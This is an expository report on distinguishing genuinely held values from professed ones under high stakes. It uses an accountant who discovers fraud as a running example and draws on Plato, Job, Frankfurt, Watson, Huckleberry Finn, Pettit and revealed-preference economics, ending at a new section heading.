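# Telling genuinely held human values from professed ones when the stakes are high

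## The question, and two meanings of high stakes

People say they value honesty, fairness or the lives of strangers. Some of them would act on those values even if they stood to lose a great deal, and others would not, but it is hard to tell them apart from their words alone. Philosophers have asked what it is to hold a value. Economists ask whether to believe what people say in surveys or what they do with their money, and psychologists ask how well people can predict their own conduct. More recently, this has also become a practical problem for engineers who want machines to infer what people value by watching them.

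This report uses one example throughout. An accountant says at a company training day that she would report any fraud she came across. Two years later she discovers that a director has been booking sales that never took place. She may lose her job if she reports him. Whatever she does next, even if she does nothing, an observer can compare it with what she said.

### Values and preferences

A professed value is one that a person says she has, whether or not she would act on it. The accountant professes one at the training day. A held value is one that a person really has, though philosophers disagree about what "really" requires. People can profess values they lack and hold values they have never put into words.

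Preferences are narrower than values, because a preference ranks particular options. If the accountant says she would sooner lose her job than keep quiet about fraud, the observer can infer a stated preference from her words. If she then keeps quiet and keeps the job, the observer can infer the opposite preference from her choice. This is a revealed preference, and economists have built a formal theory on such inferences. Neither preference is a value. To conclude from her choice that she does not value honesty, the observer needs further premises about what she believed, what else she cared about, and whether she was following her own judgement.

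### Two kinds of stakes

"High stakes" can refer to two things. The first is what a person loses by acting on a value. For the accountant that means her salary, and possibly her career and her friends at work. Researchers long had little systematic evidence of how large such losses are. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, uses court records, a professional networking site and background checks to trace the careers, finances and social lives of up to 1,168 people who had filed lawsuits under the False Claims Act, a US law, against firms they accused of defrauding the government. The loss can also be harder to see than a dismissal. In the Journal of Accountancy's *How retaliation risk complicates fraud investigations*, Fred Kohm, a partner at the accounting firm Grant Thornton, warns fellow accountants that "retaliation is real" and gives examples of its subtle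 forms.

The other kind of stakes, verdict stakes, are what a person gains or loses when people judge whether she holds the value. They can be high when acting on the value requires almost no sacrifice, and low when acting on it would ruin her, as four versions of the accountant's situation show.

| | Little hangs on how others judge her | Much hangs on how others judge her |
|---|---|---|
| **Reporting costs her little** | She finds the fraud in her last week before retirement and fills in an anonymous form. | She has applied to run the audit department. A supplier has padded an invoice, reporting it takes ten minutes, and the hiring panel will hear what she did. |
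| **Reporting costs her a great deal** | Only the director would ever learn who reported him, and he can end her career. | Regulators are already in the building. Reporting will end her career at the company, and they may take her licence if they decide that she was complicit. |

If she stands to lose a lot by acting, she has a reason to stay silent even if she holds the value, while high verdict stakes give her a reason to look honest even if she doesn't hold it. Some writers argue that an observer can learn about a person's values only from acts that require a sacrifice, and they are referring to the first kind of stakes.

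### How a profession and an act come apart

Suppose the accountant keeps quiet. At least five different histories fit the facts, and from the outside they can look the same.

She may have lied at the training day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the most widely accepted definition, on which to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. So she lied if she was sure, while she spoke, that she would keep quiet. Because the definition depends on what the speaker believes, a lie can turn out to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there. Likewise, an accountant who lied about what she would do might surprise herself and report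 the director, and her statement would then have been both insincere and true.

Self-deception is different because a self-deceived speaker believes what she says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives a minimal description in which some motive or emotion leads a person to acquire and keep a false belief despite contrary evidence, and her behaviour may suggest that she is partly aware of the truth. The accountant, for example, may have looked away from irregularities in two earlier jobs and found an innocent explanation for each, because she likes to think of herself as someone who would speak up. How sincere that makes her is debatable. On the traditional model, she deceives herself much as one person deceives another, so she must also believe the truth at some level. For the philosopher Alfred Mele, it is enough, roughly, that her desires bias how she handles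 the evidence, that she ends up with a false belief which her evidence tells against, and that she is aware of a significant chance that she is wrong.

She may have had no particular wish to flatter herself and simply misjudged how frightened she would be, having never been in such a position. But "I would report it" is often more than a forecast. It can be close to a promise, which raises the question of whether she should have made it if she knew how often people fail. Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, considers people who promise to do something despite evidence of a significant chance that they won't, and argues that they need be neither insincere nor irrational. When the action is up to them, what they can rationally believe they will do depends partly on their reasons for doing it. *The Promising Puzzle* starts from the same difficulty and points out that a ban on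 such promises would rule out many others, such as promises to stay faithful or to quit smoking. An accountant who knows the odds can therefore still say sincerely that she would speak up.

In the fourth history, the accountant loses her nerve. She judges that, all things considered, she ought to report the director, and she believes that she can, but she intentionally does not. This fits Donald Davidson's definition of acting against one's better judgement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) presents it. Davidson thought it "absolutely certain" that such actions exist, though he granted that nobody could prove it. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare held that they are impossible, because sincerely accepting "I ought to do this" involves doing it when the time comes, if one can. On his view, an accountant who stayed silent either was psychologically unable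 to report or had used "ought" in what he called an inverted-commas sense, meaning only that other people would say she ought to. If Hare is right, weakness of will cannot explain her silence, and if she was able to report, her silence shows that she did not sincerely believe she ought to.

Richard Holton instead defines weakness of will as giving up a resolution that one made precisely to withstand a temptation one foresaw. Suppose the accountant resolved at the training day to hold out against fear, and fear has since led her to think that silence is best after all. Holton would count that as weakness of will, but on Davidson's definition she has only changed her mind, since she is no longer acting against her present judgement.

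Finally, she may value honesty as she said, but value something else more. Perhaps her son's medical treatment depends on the company's insurance, and she concludes that she must not put it at risk. She is acting on her judgement, so this is not weakness of will. Her choice is no more puzzling than that of a diner who agrees that dry cereal is the healthier dessert but orders chocolate mousse because it is better overall. What she said at the training day was true, but nobody had asked her how she would weigh honesty against her son's treatment.

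Of these five speakers, only the liar was insincere, but sincerity does not settle whether a speaker holds the value. The mother may well hold it, and even the liar might, if she hates fraud but knows she is a coward.

### Glaucon's two cases

An observer can also misjudge someone's values when their words and actions agree. Suppose the accountant does report the director, and he is the only person blocking her promotion. She has done what an honest accountant would do, but she may have done it for the promotion. Two ancient texts discuss this problem, and each describes an imagined test for it.

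In Book II of Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, a young man called Glaucon challenges Socrates to show that justice is worth having for its own sake. Glaucon says most people think that those who practise justice do so unwillingly, because they lack the power to get away with injustice. He does not share this view, but he has never heard anyone refute it properly, so he argues for it as strongly as he can.

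Glaucon begins his argument with a story about a shepherd in Lydia. The shepherd climbs into a chasm opened by an earthquake, takes a gold ring from a corpse and finds that turning the setting towards his palm makes him invisible. He gets himself sent to court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom. Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one given to a just man and the other to an unjust man. On the popular view, both would steal and kill as they pleased, which would prove that the just man had only ever been just because he had to be.

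The ring removes the verdict stakes, because nobody can see who did what and so the wearer faces no punishment or disgrace. It also adds temptation. The wearer can now safely take anything he likes, so he gives up more by staying just. For the accountant, the equivalent would be a share in the director's profits that no audit could ever trace to her. Glaucon adds that if someone owned the ring and never touched another person's goods, his neighbours would privately think him an idiot but praise him to one another's faces, for fear of suffering injustice themselves.

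Glaucon's other case concerns reputation. A man who seems just will receive honours and rewards, so nobody can tell whether he cares about justice itself or only about what it brings him. Glaucon therefore imagines a man who does no wrong but whom everyone believes, all his life, to be thoroughly unjust, and compares him with a perfectly unjust man who has a spotless reputation. Those who praise injustice will say that people will whip the just man, rack him, burn out his eyes and finally impale him, or crucify him in Paul Shorey's translation, *Plato's Republic Book II*.

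This test removes every reward for being thought just and adds the punishments that fall on the unjust. Everyone has already wrongly judged the man unjust, and nothing he does can change that. The accountant would be in his place if she refused any part in the fraud and her whole profession believed that she had run it. Glaucon uses the test to challenge Socrates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* describes the challenge as showing that a just person who is unlucky and scorned still lives a better life than an unjust person whom everyone rewards. To compare the two lives, Glaucon must first separate justice from its rewards, and an observer of the accountant has to do the same. Glaucon's brother Adeimantus suggests that this is hard in ordinary life because fathers urge their sons to be just by pointing to the good name it will bring them.

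### The wager over Job

The Book of Job, in the Hebrew Bible, raises the same suspicion about piety. Job is blameless, and he is also the richest man in the East, with ten children, seven thousand sheep and three thousand camels. God says there is no one like him on earth. The Adversary, a figure in the heavenly court whom some translations call Satan, asks in Biblia's *Job 1:1–22*, "Does Job fear God for nothing?" He points out that God has protected Job and blessed everything he does, and says Job will blaspheme to God's face if God takes it all away. The Adversary is in effect betting that Job is pious only because he is rewarded. Job's piety can't prove otherwise while the rewards continue, because a man who cared only about his wealth would have prayed just as often.

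God accepts, on condition that the Adversary does not touch Job himself. In the Posen Library's *Prologue to Job*, four messengers arrive one after another to tell Job that raiders have taken the oxen and asses, fire has burned up the sheep, other raiders have driven off the camels, and a great wind has brought a house down on his children. Job tears his robe, throws himself on the ground and blesses God's name. In Biblia's *Job 1:1–2:13*, God points out that Job has kept his integrity although the Adversary incited God to destroy him "for nothing", using the Adversary's own phrase against him.

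The Adversary answers that the test was too easy, because "all that a man has he will give up for his life". God now lets him attack Job's body as long as he spares Job's life, and Job sits in ashes, scraping his inflamed skin with a piece of broken pot. His wife tells him to blaspheme and die. He asks her whether people should accept good from God but not evil.

Losing his herds and children takes away what Job's piety had seemed to earn, and the disease then adds pain. Neither is a cost of acting in the sense defined above, because Job suffers both whatever he says, and nobody offers to restore his herds if he curses God. The accountant, however, keeps her job if she stays silent. Her position would be closer to Job's if the company had promoted her for her scruples, then dismissed her for no reason she could see, and left her to decide whether to keep them. Much depends on how Job behaves,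 but nobody in the prologue tells him about the conversation in heaven, so he doesn't know that anyone has questioned his motives.

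## What makes a value genuinely held

Glaucon and the Adversary both assume that there is a fact about what a man really cares about, and that taking away his rewards would reveal it. Neither explains what sort of fact it is. Philosophers have since offered at least four answers. To hold a value may be to be disposed to act on it, to endorse it on reflection, to care about it in feeling and attention as well as in action, or to be someone it would guide across many different circumstances. All four accounts give the same answer about a person whose words, feelings and actions match. They give different answers when her actions conflict with her thoughts or feelings, and an observer would need to look for different evidence under each.

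### Values as dispositions to act

On the simplest account, valuing honesty means being disposed to act honestly. The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry came close to this view. He held that anything a person takes an interest in has value because of that interest, and he counted desiring, liking and seeking as forms of interest.

Something can have a disposition without ever having shown it. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and an accountant may be disposed to report fraud even if she has never come across any. To test her, an observer would wait until she came across fraud and see whether she reported it, preferably more than once.

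The account explains why people discount fine speeches. Watson, who rejects it, grants in *Free Agency* (1975) that if someone were never inclined to act on an alleged value in suitable circumstances, this would disconfirm the claim that she had it. There can also be good reason to ignore what produces the disposition. Vredenburgh argues in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (2023) that when different psychological mechanisms can produce the same disposition, the disposition may explain a choice better than the mechanisms do. One of the accountant's colleagues might report fraud out of anger and another out of religious duty. An employer who only wants to know whether they would report it doesn't need to know their motives. The economist Amartya Sen would object, though, that choosing from commitment differs from choosing what one prefers.

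The account has trouble with the unwilling addict, a character the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made famous in a 1971 paper. The addict hates his addiction and struggles against it, but he takes the drug whenever he can get it. If his values are his dispositions to act, he values the drug above almost everything, yet hardly anyone who knew him would say so. Watson gives a more everyday case, a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, even though he places no value on injuring him.

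A defender of the account can reply that the addict is also disposed to pour the drug away and ask friends to lock him in. But the defender then has to explain why these dispositions reveal what he values and the injections do not, and the behaviour alone does not settle that. Watson, arguing from the other side, admits a similar difficulty. Wanting something already means being disposed to try to get it, so valuing is hard to distinguish from mere wanting by behaviour.

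### Values as what a person endorses

Frankfurt describes the addict in terms of desires about desires. The craving for the drug is a first-order desire, and a wish to have or not to have that craving is a second-order desire. Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that actually moves a person to act, and a person has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be her will. A person can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. For example, a man who is curious about addiction may want to feel the craving without ever wanting to act on it.

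MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes contrast the unwilling addict with an addict Frankfurt calls a wanton. The wanton may also have conflicting desires, but he has no preference about which one he acts on. Both men take the drug, but only the unwilling addict wants not to act on his desire for it. Frankfurt was explaining free will. On his view, as summarized in Pomona College's notes, the unwilling addict is unfree because his will is not the will he wants to have. The same distinction suggests an account of values as the motives a person wants to be moved by.

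Watson objects that second-order volitions are only more desires. If a man can fail to care which of his first-order desires moves him to act, he can also fail to care about his second-order ones, and then he would need a third order. Frankfurt had foreseen this and answered that a decisive commitment ends the series. Watson finds this arbitrary, since it amounts to announcing that no further questions will arise. He also thinks Frankfurt has the sequence backwards. The accountant usually begins by asking whether she should report the director, not whether she wants to act from fear or from duty. If she decides that she should make the report, the wish to be moved by duty follows from that decision.

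Watson therefore separates two systems within a person. The valuational system is the set of considerations that combine with her factual beliefs to produce her all-things-considered judgements about what to do. The motivational system is whatever moves her to act. The two overlap a great deal, but the addict is moved to act against her own judgement. A person's values, on this view, are the principles and ends that she would describe, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as making up a good, fulfilling and defensible life.

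This accounts for people who feel estranged from their own strong and lasting desires, and for people who feel estranged from their consciences. Someone brought up to think divorce wicked may still recoil from it when she sees no justification for staying married. Watson attributes her aversion to her upbringing and denies that it is one of her values, even if she expresses it in moral language.

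The test is to ask the accountant when she is calm and has nothing to gain from a flattering answer, and to ask again later. Watson says that a desire can colour a person's judgement for as long as it lasts. The accountant may think silence is sensible while she is afraid, then regret it when the fear passes. But calm does not always settle the question. *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (Sebo, 2014) describes a person who puts career slightly ahead of family at work and family slightly ahead of career at home. She may be calm in both places. Watson allows that a standpoint can contain unresolved conflicts, though he suspects that someone with a severe enough split has no standpoint.

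### Huckleberry Finn's lie

In Mark Twain's 1884 novel, a white boy called Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck accepts what everyone in Missouri has taught him, that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner. His conscience torments him until he decides to turn Jim in. He sets off in a canoe and meets two armed slave hunters, who ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, so he says the man is white. Afterwards he despises himself for lacking "the spunk of a rabbit".

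If Huck's values are what he endorses, it seems that his lie was a lapse from them and that he would have been truer to himself if he had betrayed his friend Jim. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, largely accepts this description, although he is glad of the lapse. He sees a conflict between Huck's morality, which is bad, and his sympathy, which is a feeling and involves no judgement about what he ought to do. Bennett's evidence is that all of Huck's reasons favour betraying Jim. Huck asks himself what Miss Watson, Jim's owner, ever did to deserve this, but he has no such argument for protecting Jim, whose gratitude just makes him feel sick.

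Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, thinks that Huck may have been acting on a reason without knowing it. He keeps noticing things that show Jim to be a person like himself, though he never deliberates about them. He even apologises to Jim, which his society would have thought absurd. When he has the chance to betray Jim, he is reluctant largely because he has come to see him as a person, and Jim's being a person is also what makes the betrayal wrong. Arpaly calls doing the right thing against one's own judgement inverse akrasia, from the Greek word for weakness of will. She compares Huck to a student who waves Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* about and preaches selfishness, but loses sleep helping his classmates. If she is right, such people hold values that contradict the ones they profess, and a calm interview would bring out only the professed ones.

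However, the lie is weak evidence that Huck recognized Jim's full humanity. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, points to the end of the novel, where Huck helps his friend Tom Sawyer prolong Jim's imprisonment for three weeks as a game. They hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth, and fill his cabin with rats. Clarke suggests that when Huck lied to the slave hunters, he had unconsciously concluded only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than other enslaved people. That would explain the lie equally well, and it fits the later cruelty better.

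In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton doubts that Huck acted against his judgement. For a reading tour that began in 1895, Twain added a line in which Huck, paddling away, cannot tell whether he is doing right or wrong. Holton thinks Huck was weak-willed in the sense of abandoning his resolutions, plausibly twice, since he had earlier promised Jim not to tell. But he thinks Huck had no settled judgement to act against when he lied. Arpaly has replied that her argument does not depend on reading Twain correctly. Holton answers that philosophers have failed to produce a realistic case of someone who acts for a moral reason with no inkling that it is one. If he is right, a person like Huck has some access to the value that moves him, and a patient questioner might get him to recognise it.

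### Values as patterns of caring

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler includes reflection in his account of valuing but does not treat it as sufficient. *Valuing and Believing Valuable* (Kubala, 2017) sets out his four conditions for valuing something for its own sake. A person must believe that it is good or worthy, be prone to a range of emotions about it depending on what happens to it, experience those emotions as appropriate, and tend to treat considerations about it as reasons when deciding what to do. Someone who values opera believes that going to the opera is worthwhile, is moved by a great finale and disappointed when bad weather stops a performance, finds both reactions appropriate, and plans some of her evenings around opera.

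The best argument for the account is that people believe many things are valuable without valuing them. For example, the philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir notes that someone can judge the Icelandic sagas valuable without being emotionally invested in them. As Kubala says, people have limited time and feeling, but they can in principle judge the worth of any number of things. The accountant could therefore sincerely believe that honesty matters without valuing it, if other people's frauds never bothered her and she never considered honesty when making decisions.

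Kubala argues that people can also value something without believing it is worthwhile. His character Rafael thinks professional sport is a waste of time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, he starts watching matches in pubs, learns about the German players and is upset when Spain scores in the final. He thinks his disappointment is entirely appropriate but still denies that football is worthwhile. Kubala concludes that he values it anyway. Rafael might value only the excitement of the tournament. Kubala would test this by seeing whether he still watches and cares about football after the tournament ends. Similarly, if an accountant seems outraged by fraud but also dislikes the director, an observer could see how she reacts when a friend falsifies the books.

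Even without the condition about belief, Huck would not count as valuing Jim's freedom, because he also fails the condition about appropriate emotions. He regards his own loyalty as weakness. Chandra Sripada's account of caring, which Rudy-Hiller describes in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, fits Huck better. On this account, a person who cares about something has desires directed at it for its own sake, is committed to sustaining those desires if they fade, and is disposed to judge it favourably and to respond emotionally to how it fares. A person can care in this way without endorsing it, and can also be mistaken in thinking that she cares.

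On such an account, even deliberate, principled conduct can mislead an observer about what someone values. Rudy-Hiller distinguishes caring about what a norm protects from merely being in its grip. Someone who has kept kosher since childhood may realise that the rules mean nothing to her. Rudy-Hiller also imagines a version of Huckleberry Finn who overcomes his reluctance and turns Jim in. He would be acting on his considered judgement but against what he really cares about. Rudy-Hiller thinks he would still deserve blame.

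To apply the test, an observer has to follow a person's feelings, attention and reasoning over time, and a few weeks may not be enough. Arpaly opens her paper with Flaubert's Madame Bovary, who takes up good works after the end of a love affair and a long illness. She sews clothes for the poor, sends wood to women in childbirth and is tender with her daughter. An observer who had known her only in those weeks would have found that her feelings, attention and actions agreed. But she loses interest in the orphans she had been helping when her next lover appears.

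### Values as guides across circumstances

Madame Bovary's charity has no hold on her once her circumstances change. The philosopher Philip Pettit makes this kind of hold central to honesty, love and respect. In *Restating the claims* (2018), he argues that to give someone your honesty, you must tell her the truth now and be disposed to tell it in other circumstances where the reasons for honesty still apply, even very improbable ones. Likewise, a lover whose care would vanish if you turned out to have a name she disliked does not love you, even if there is no real chance of your having that name.

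Pettit argues that people want natural harms to be improbable, which is why they are content with a vaccine. When the harm depends on another person's free choice, they want security as well, even if that person will almost certainly never choose it. An honest person doesn't consider a profitable lie an option when deliberating. A bookkeeper who tells the truth only because nobody has yet offered her enough to lie isn't an honest person, even though what she tells her employer is true.

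Pettit describes what it takes to give someone honesty, but the idea extends easily to what it is to value honesty. A claim about the accountant's values should predict both what she does in her present situation and what she would do if she learned something new or expected her colleagues to behave differently. This is still an account in terms of dispositions, but it improves on the simple version by specifying how wide a range of circumstances matters and which failures to overlook. The test cases should vary in the size of the sums, whether friends or enemies are involved, and whether there are witnesses. Nobody can run most of these cases, so the observer needs a good general understanding of what motivates the accountant to fill in the rest. Psychologists who think that situations explain more of people's conduct than character does doubt that many people would pass.

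Some failures to act on a value clearly shouldn't count as evidence that a person doesn't hold it. Suppose a father who has never stolen anything breaks into a pharmacy at night because his child will die without a medicine. It would be absurd to conclude that he never cared about other people's property. Pettit allows for such cases by saying that the demands of honesty, love or respect lapse when a weightier consideration overrides them, or when something that accepted criteria would excuse prevents a person from acting on them or removes her capacity to do so. But the more exceptions there are, the less we can infer from any failure. The accountant could offer her mortgage as an excuse, just as the father could offer his child's illness, and people disagree about how much should outrank honesty.

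*On Love's Robustness* (2018) argues that robust care is neither necessary nor sufficient for love. A similar doubt arises about honesty. Strict training might leave a man unable to lie in any circumstances, even though he saw no point in telling the truth and wished he could lie. He would pass every test of robustness, but on the endorsement and caring accounts he would not value honesty. A value that is robust at one time also may not last. Pettit accepts that the disposition may not be very stable, so the accountant could have held the value on the training day and lost it in the two years since.

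### Whether a sincere judgement must motivate

Some of these disagreements depend on an older dispute about moral judgement. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must be at least a little motivated to do it. Externalists hold that most people want to do what they think is right, but that someone could sincerely judge an act to be right and have no motivation to do it.

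R. M. Hare held an especially strong form of internalism, since he denied that weakness of will is possible. Most internalists claim only that a sincere moral judgment brings some motivation, which fear or greed may outweigh, and many add that depression or irrationality can suppress it entirely. They argue that it would be very odd for someone to say that reporting the director was the right thing to do but that she had no inclination at all to do it. A listener would suspect her of using "right" in Hare's inverted-commas sense. Internalists also point out that when people change their minds about what is right, their motives tend to change too. Externalists reply that ordinary goodwill is enough to explain this, and that it is easy to imagine an amoralist who fully understands what morality requires and does not care.

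In *Free Agency*, Watson wrote that to think a thing good is at the same time to desire it. By 1987, Kubala reports, he had come to think it a mistake to equate valuing something with judging it good, because that judgement does not always motivate the person who makes it.

Suppose someone professes honesty for forty years and never acts on it. An internalist cannot conclude from that record alone that she was insincere, because a weak motive can be outweighed every time. But if she had clear opportunities and a sound mind and never felt the slightest pull towards honesty, the internalist will conclude that she did not sincerely judge that she ought to be honest. An externalist can accept that she did, but one who shares Scheffler's view of valuing will still deny that she values honesty. So the two may well agree that she does not hold the value, and disagree only about whether she professed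 it sincerely.

### Absent, outweighed and ineffective values

Most people who fail to act on a professed value are harder to classify, because they do feel some pull. Watson describes two men who abstain from sex. One decides that celibacy is the most fulfilling life for him but admits that there is something to be said for sex. The other thinks that his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees nothing to be said for acting on them. Only the first believes that he is giving anything up, because he places some value on sex, though something else outweighs it.

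The father at the pharmacy, like the man who chose celibacy, did what he thought best and recognises that it had a downside. Bennett describes a different sort of parent, a mother whose sick child clings to her and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. If she gives in and keeps the doctor away, she acts on her feeling for the child even though she still judges that he needs the doctor. Watson's explanation is that appetites and emotions such as fear can move people independently of what they judge to be good. He concedes that this doesn't separate weakness of will from compulsion. The mother and a kleptomaniac are both moved to act against their judgement, and saying which of them could have resisted requires a further account of what it means for a desire to be strong.

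Suppose the accountant has kept quiet. Her reason might show in what she thinks of her silence afterwards, and in what it would take for her to speak up.

| | What she thinks of her silence | What would lead her to report |
|---|---|---|
| **She does not value honesty** | She sees no loss in it, though she may worry about discovery. | A reward, or a threat to expose her. |
| **Something outweighs honesty** | She is sorry for the people the fraud harms, but she would make the same choice again. | Another way to pay for her son's treatment. |
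| **Honesty fails to control what she does** | She thinks she chose wrongly and wants to guard against doing it again. | Less fear, for instance if a colleague went with her. |

Regret is easy to fake, so her answers about her silence are weaker evidence than what she does when her circumstances change.

### How the four accounts read the accountant's silence

Suppose that six months after finding the false sales, she has told nobody. She has copied the invoices to a memory stick, she sleeps badly, and she has twice drafted an email to the auditors and deleted it. When her sister asks what someone in her position should do, she immediately says they should report it.

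If a value is a disposition to act, her silence is the main evidence, and it suggests that she doesn't value honesty. The copies and the deleted emails suggest that she is somewhat disposed to report, but so far her disposition to protect herself has been stronger. On Watson's view, the conversation with her sister matters more. If she is not deceiving herself, she values honesty, and her silence comes from weakness of will. That conclusion would change if she added that her son's treatment had to come first.

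Someone who follows Scheffler would take her sleepless nights seriously but would want to know whether the fraud itself troubled her or she was afraid of being blamed. If she would sleep soundly once the director had hidden the fraud for good, she was worried about her own safety rather than the fraud. On an account like Pettit's, her silence in this one situation settles little until the observer knows whether something trumped her reasons for honesty or took away her ability to act on them. The observer would need to know whether she would speak up if the company had an anonymous hotline, if her son were insured elsewhere, or if she found the same fraud at a firm where nobody could hurt her. If she would keep quiet even then, she does not hold the value, however sincerely she answered her sister.

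## Whether choices reveal what people value

The accountant could have reported the director but stayed silent for six months. An observer must make assumptions before concluding that she prefers her job to honesty, whatever she tells her sister. Economists have studied this kind of inference closely in their theory of revealed preference, which began with shoppers, and the long dispute over that theory has made clear what those assumptions are.

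### Samuelson and the weak axiom

In the 1930s economists explained what people buy by assuming that they maximise utility, though many economists thought utility could not be measured. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory on prices, incomes and purchases, which anyone can observe. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the basket she bought.

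Her choices yield a ranking only if they fit together. The weak axiom of revealed preference sets a minimum standard: if she ever buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she never buys B when she could have afforded A. Suppose she spends all her money each time, buying basket x at prices p and a different basket y at prices q, and write p·y for what y costs at prices p. The axiom then requires that

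if p·y ≤ p·x, then q·x > q·y.

If a shopper could afford y when she bought x, then she must not have been able to afford x when she bought y. The shopper in this table breaks that rule. Basket A holds 2 loaves of bread and 4 cheeses, and basket B holds 6 loaves and 2 cheeses.

| | Price of a loaf | Price of a cheese | Money to spend | Cost of A | Cost of B | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
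| **Week 1** | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | A |
| **Week 2** | 2 | 1 | 14 | 8 | 14 | B |

She could afford both baskets in both weeks. In the first week she revealed a preference for A over B, and in the second for B over A.

Supposing that she likes the two baskets equally doesn't make her choices consistent. In the second week, her 14 would also have bought 5 loaves and 4 cheeses, which is A plus three loaves, but she chose B. So if she always wants more bread, she prefers B to A, and she should not have bought A in the first week, when B cost the same.

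The shopper may have made a mistake, or her tastes may have changed. She may also have had guests in the second week who don't eat cheese, in which case she did nothing odd. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. If he is right, an observer needs some idea of what the shopper cares about before applying the axiom.

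The weak axiom compares baskets two at a time, so it doesn't always rule out loops in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker ruled out such loops with a stronger axiom, and showed that a shopper who satisfies it buys as if she were maximising a utility function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Economists now use such functions to predict choices they have not observed. But these axioms require only that choices be consistent, so an accountant who covers up every fraud she finds could satisfy all of them.

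### Evidence of preference, or preference itself

People who say that choices reveal preferences may mean either that choices are evidence of preferences, which hardly anybody denies, or that a preference is nothing but a pattern of choices. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call the second view behaviourism. They defend the opposing view, mentalism, which holds that preferences are real but not directly observable, like electrons in physics.

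The accountant may say, "I would rather have reported him, but I stayed silent." If choices are only evidence of preferences, an observer can doubt her but has to consider whether something else explains her silence. If preferences are patterns of choice, her remark can be true only if it describes how she chooses in other situations. The sceptic at the start of this section needs at least the claim that choices are evidence of preferences, and usually talks as if preferences were patterns of choice.

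### The argument from belief

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has attacked the second claim for more than twenty years. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), he recommended abandoning the notion of revealed preference.

1. What a person chooses depends on what she believes about her options as well as on how she ranks them.
2. So two people with opposite rankings can make the same choice, if their beliefs differ.
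3. If a preference were nothing but a choice, those two people would have the same preference.
4. They do not, so a preference is something other than a choice, and nobody can infer one from the other without knowing what the person believes.

Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony likes Vesuvio better but wrongly believes it is closed. Anyone who inferred Tony's taste from where he ate would wrongly conclude that he likes Bella Napoli better.

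Hausman also points out that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. Voters care who wins, and this explains how they vote, but no single voter chooses the winner. The accountant may likewise care a great deal whether the director goes on trial or the shareholders recover their money, but she chooses only whether to report. What she expects a report to lead to depends on what she thinks other people will do.

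Hausman defines a preference as a total subjective comparative evaluation. It is comparative because it ranks options against each other, subjective because it ranks them as the person understands them, and total because it reflects everything that influences her choice except her beliefs and the constraints on her. It need not be careful or well informed, and parts of it may rest on a whim. An observer who knew all the accountant's beliefs could therefore infer from her silence that she ranked silence above reporting. But fear, her son's treatment and her regard for honesty would all have influenced that ranking, and the observer could not tell from her silence how much each had counted.

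### Sen on commitment

Amartya Sen raised a different objection, which does not depend on anyone having false beliefs. He questioned the link between choice and preference in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). In *Rational Fools* (1977), he examined the single ranking that economists assign to each person and expect to represent her interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done, and her actual choices. These can all differ, and Sen wrote that someone who had no use for such distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". Silence may help the accountant's career but ruin her sleep, and she may think she ought to report the director regardless of the effect on either. One ranking cannot match all four when they conflict, so an economist who constructs it from her choices cannot assume that it also describes her welfare or her moral views.

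He distinguished two ways people depart from narrow self-interest. In sympathy, another person's welfare affects one's own. If the shareholders' losses distress the accountant and reporting would ease her mind, she may be better off for having reported. In commitment, a person does what she thinks is right even though she expects another option would leave her better off. An observer who only sees her make the report can't tell whether she acted from sympathy or commitment.

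Sen concluded that economists need a richer description of people. The economist John Harsanyi had already given each person two rankings, one ethical and one subjective. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains that Sen objected because this provides no basis for choosing when the two conflict. Sen proposed ranking the rankings themselves, which is close to Frankfurt's idea of desires about desires. The accountant might act on a ranking that puts her job first, but place it below one that puts honesty first and that she wishes she acted on. Her silence would then reveal only the lower-placed ranking.

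Hausman thinks Sen has misread economists. He argues that a person can prefer something without believing it would make her better off. Abigail, in his example, wants the Republicans to win back the Senate, although she rightly believes that the result won't affect her own interests. Hausman thinks moral commitments help shape a person's total ranking of her options, so an accountant who ruins herself to report a fraud does what she prefers.

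Part of this dispute is about how to use the word "preference". Both men accept that a choice need not show what is good for the chooser. They disagree about whether a commitment can move someone to act without first changing how she ranks her options overall. If it can, as Sen thought, an observer who knew all her beliefs could still misjudge her ranking from her actions.

### A promise to move furniture

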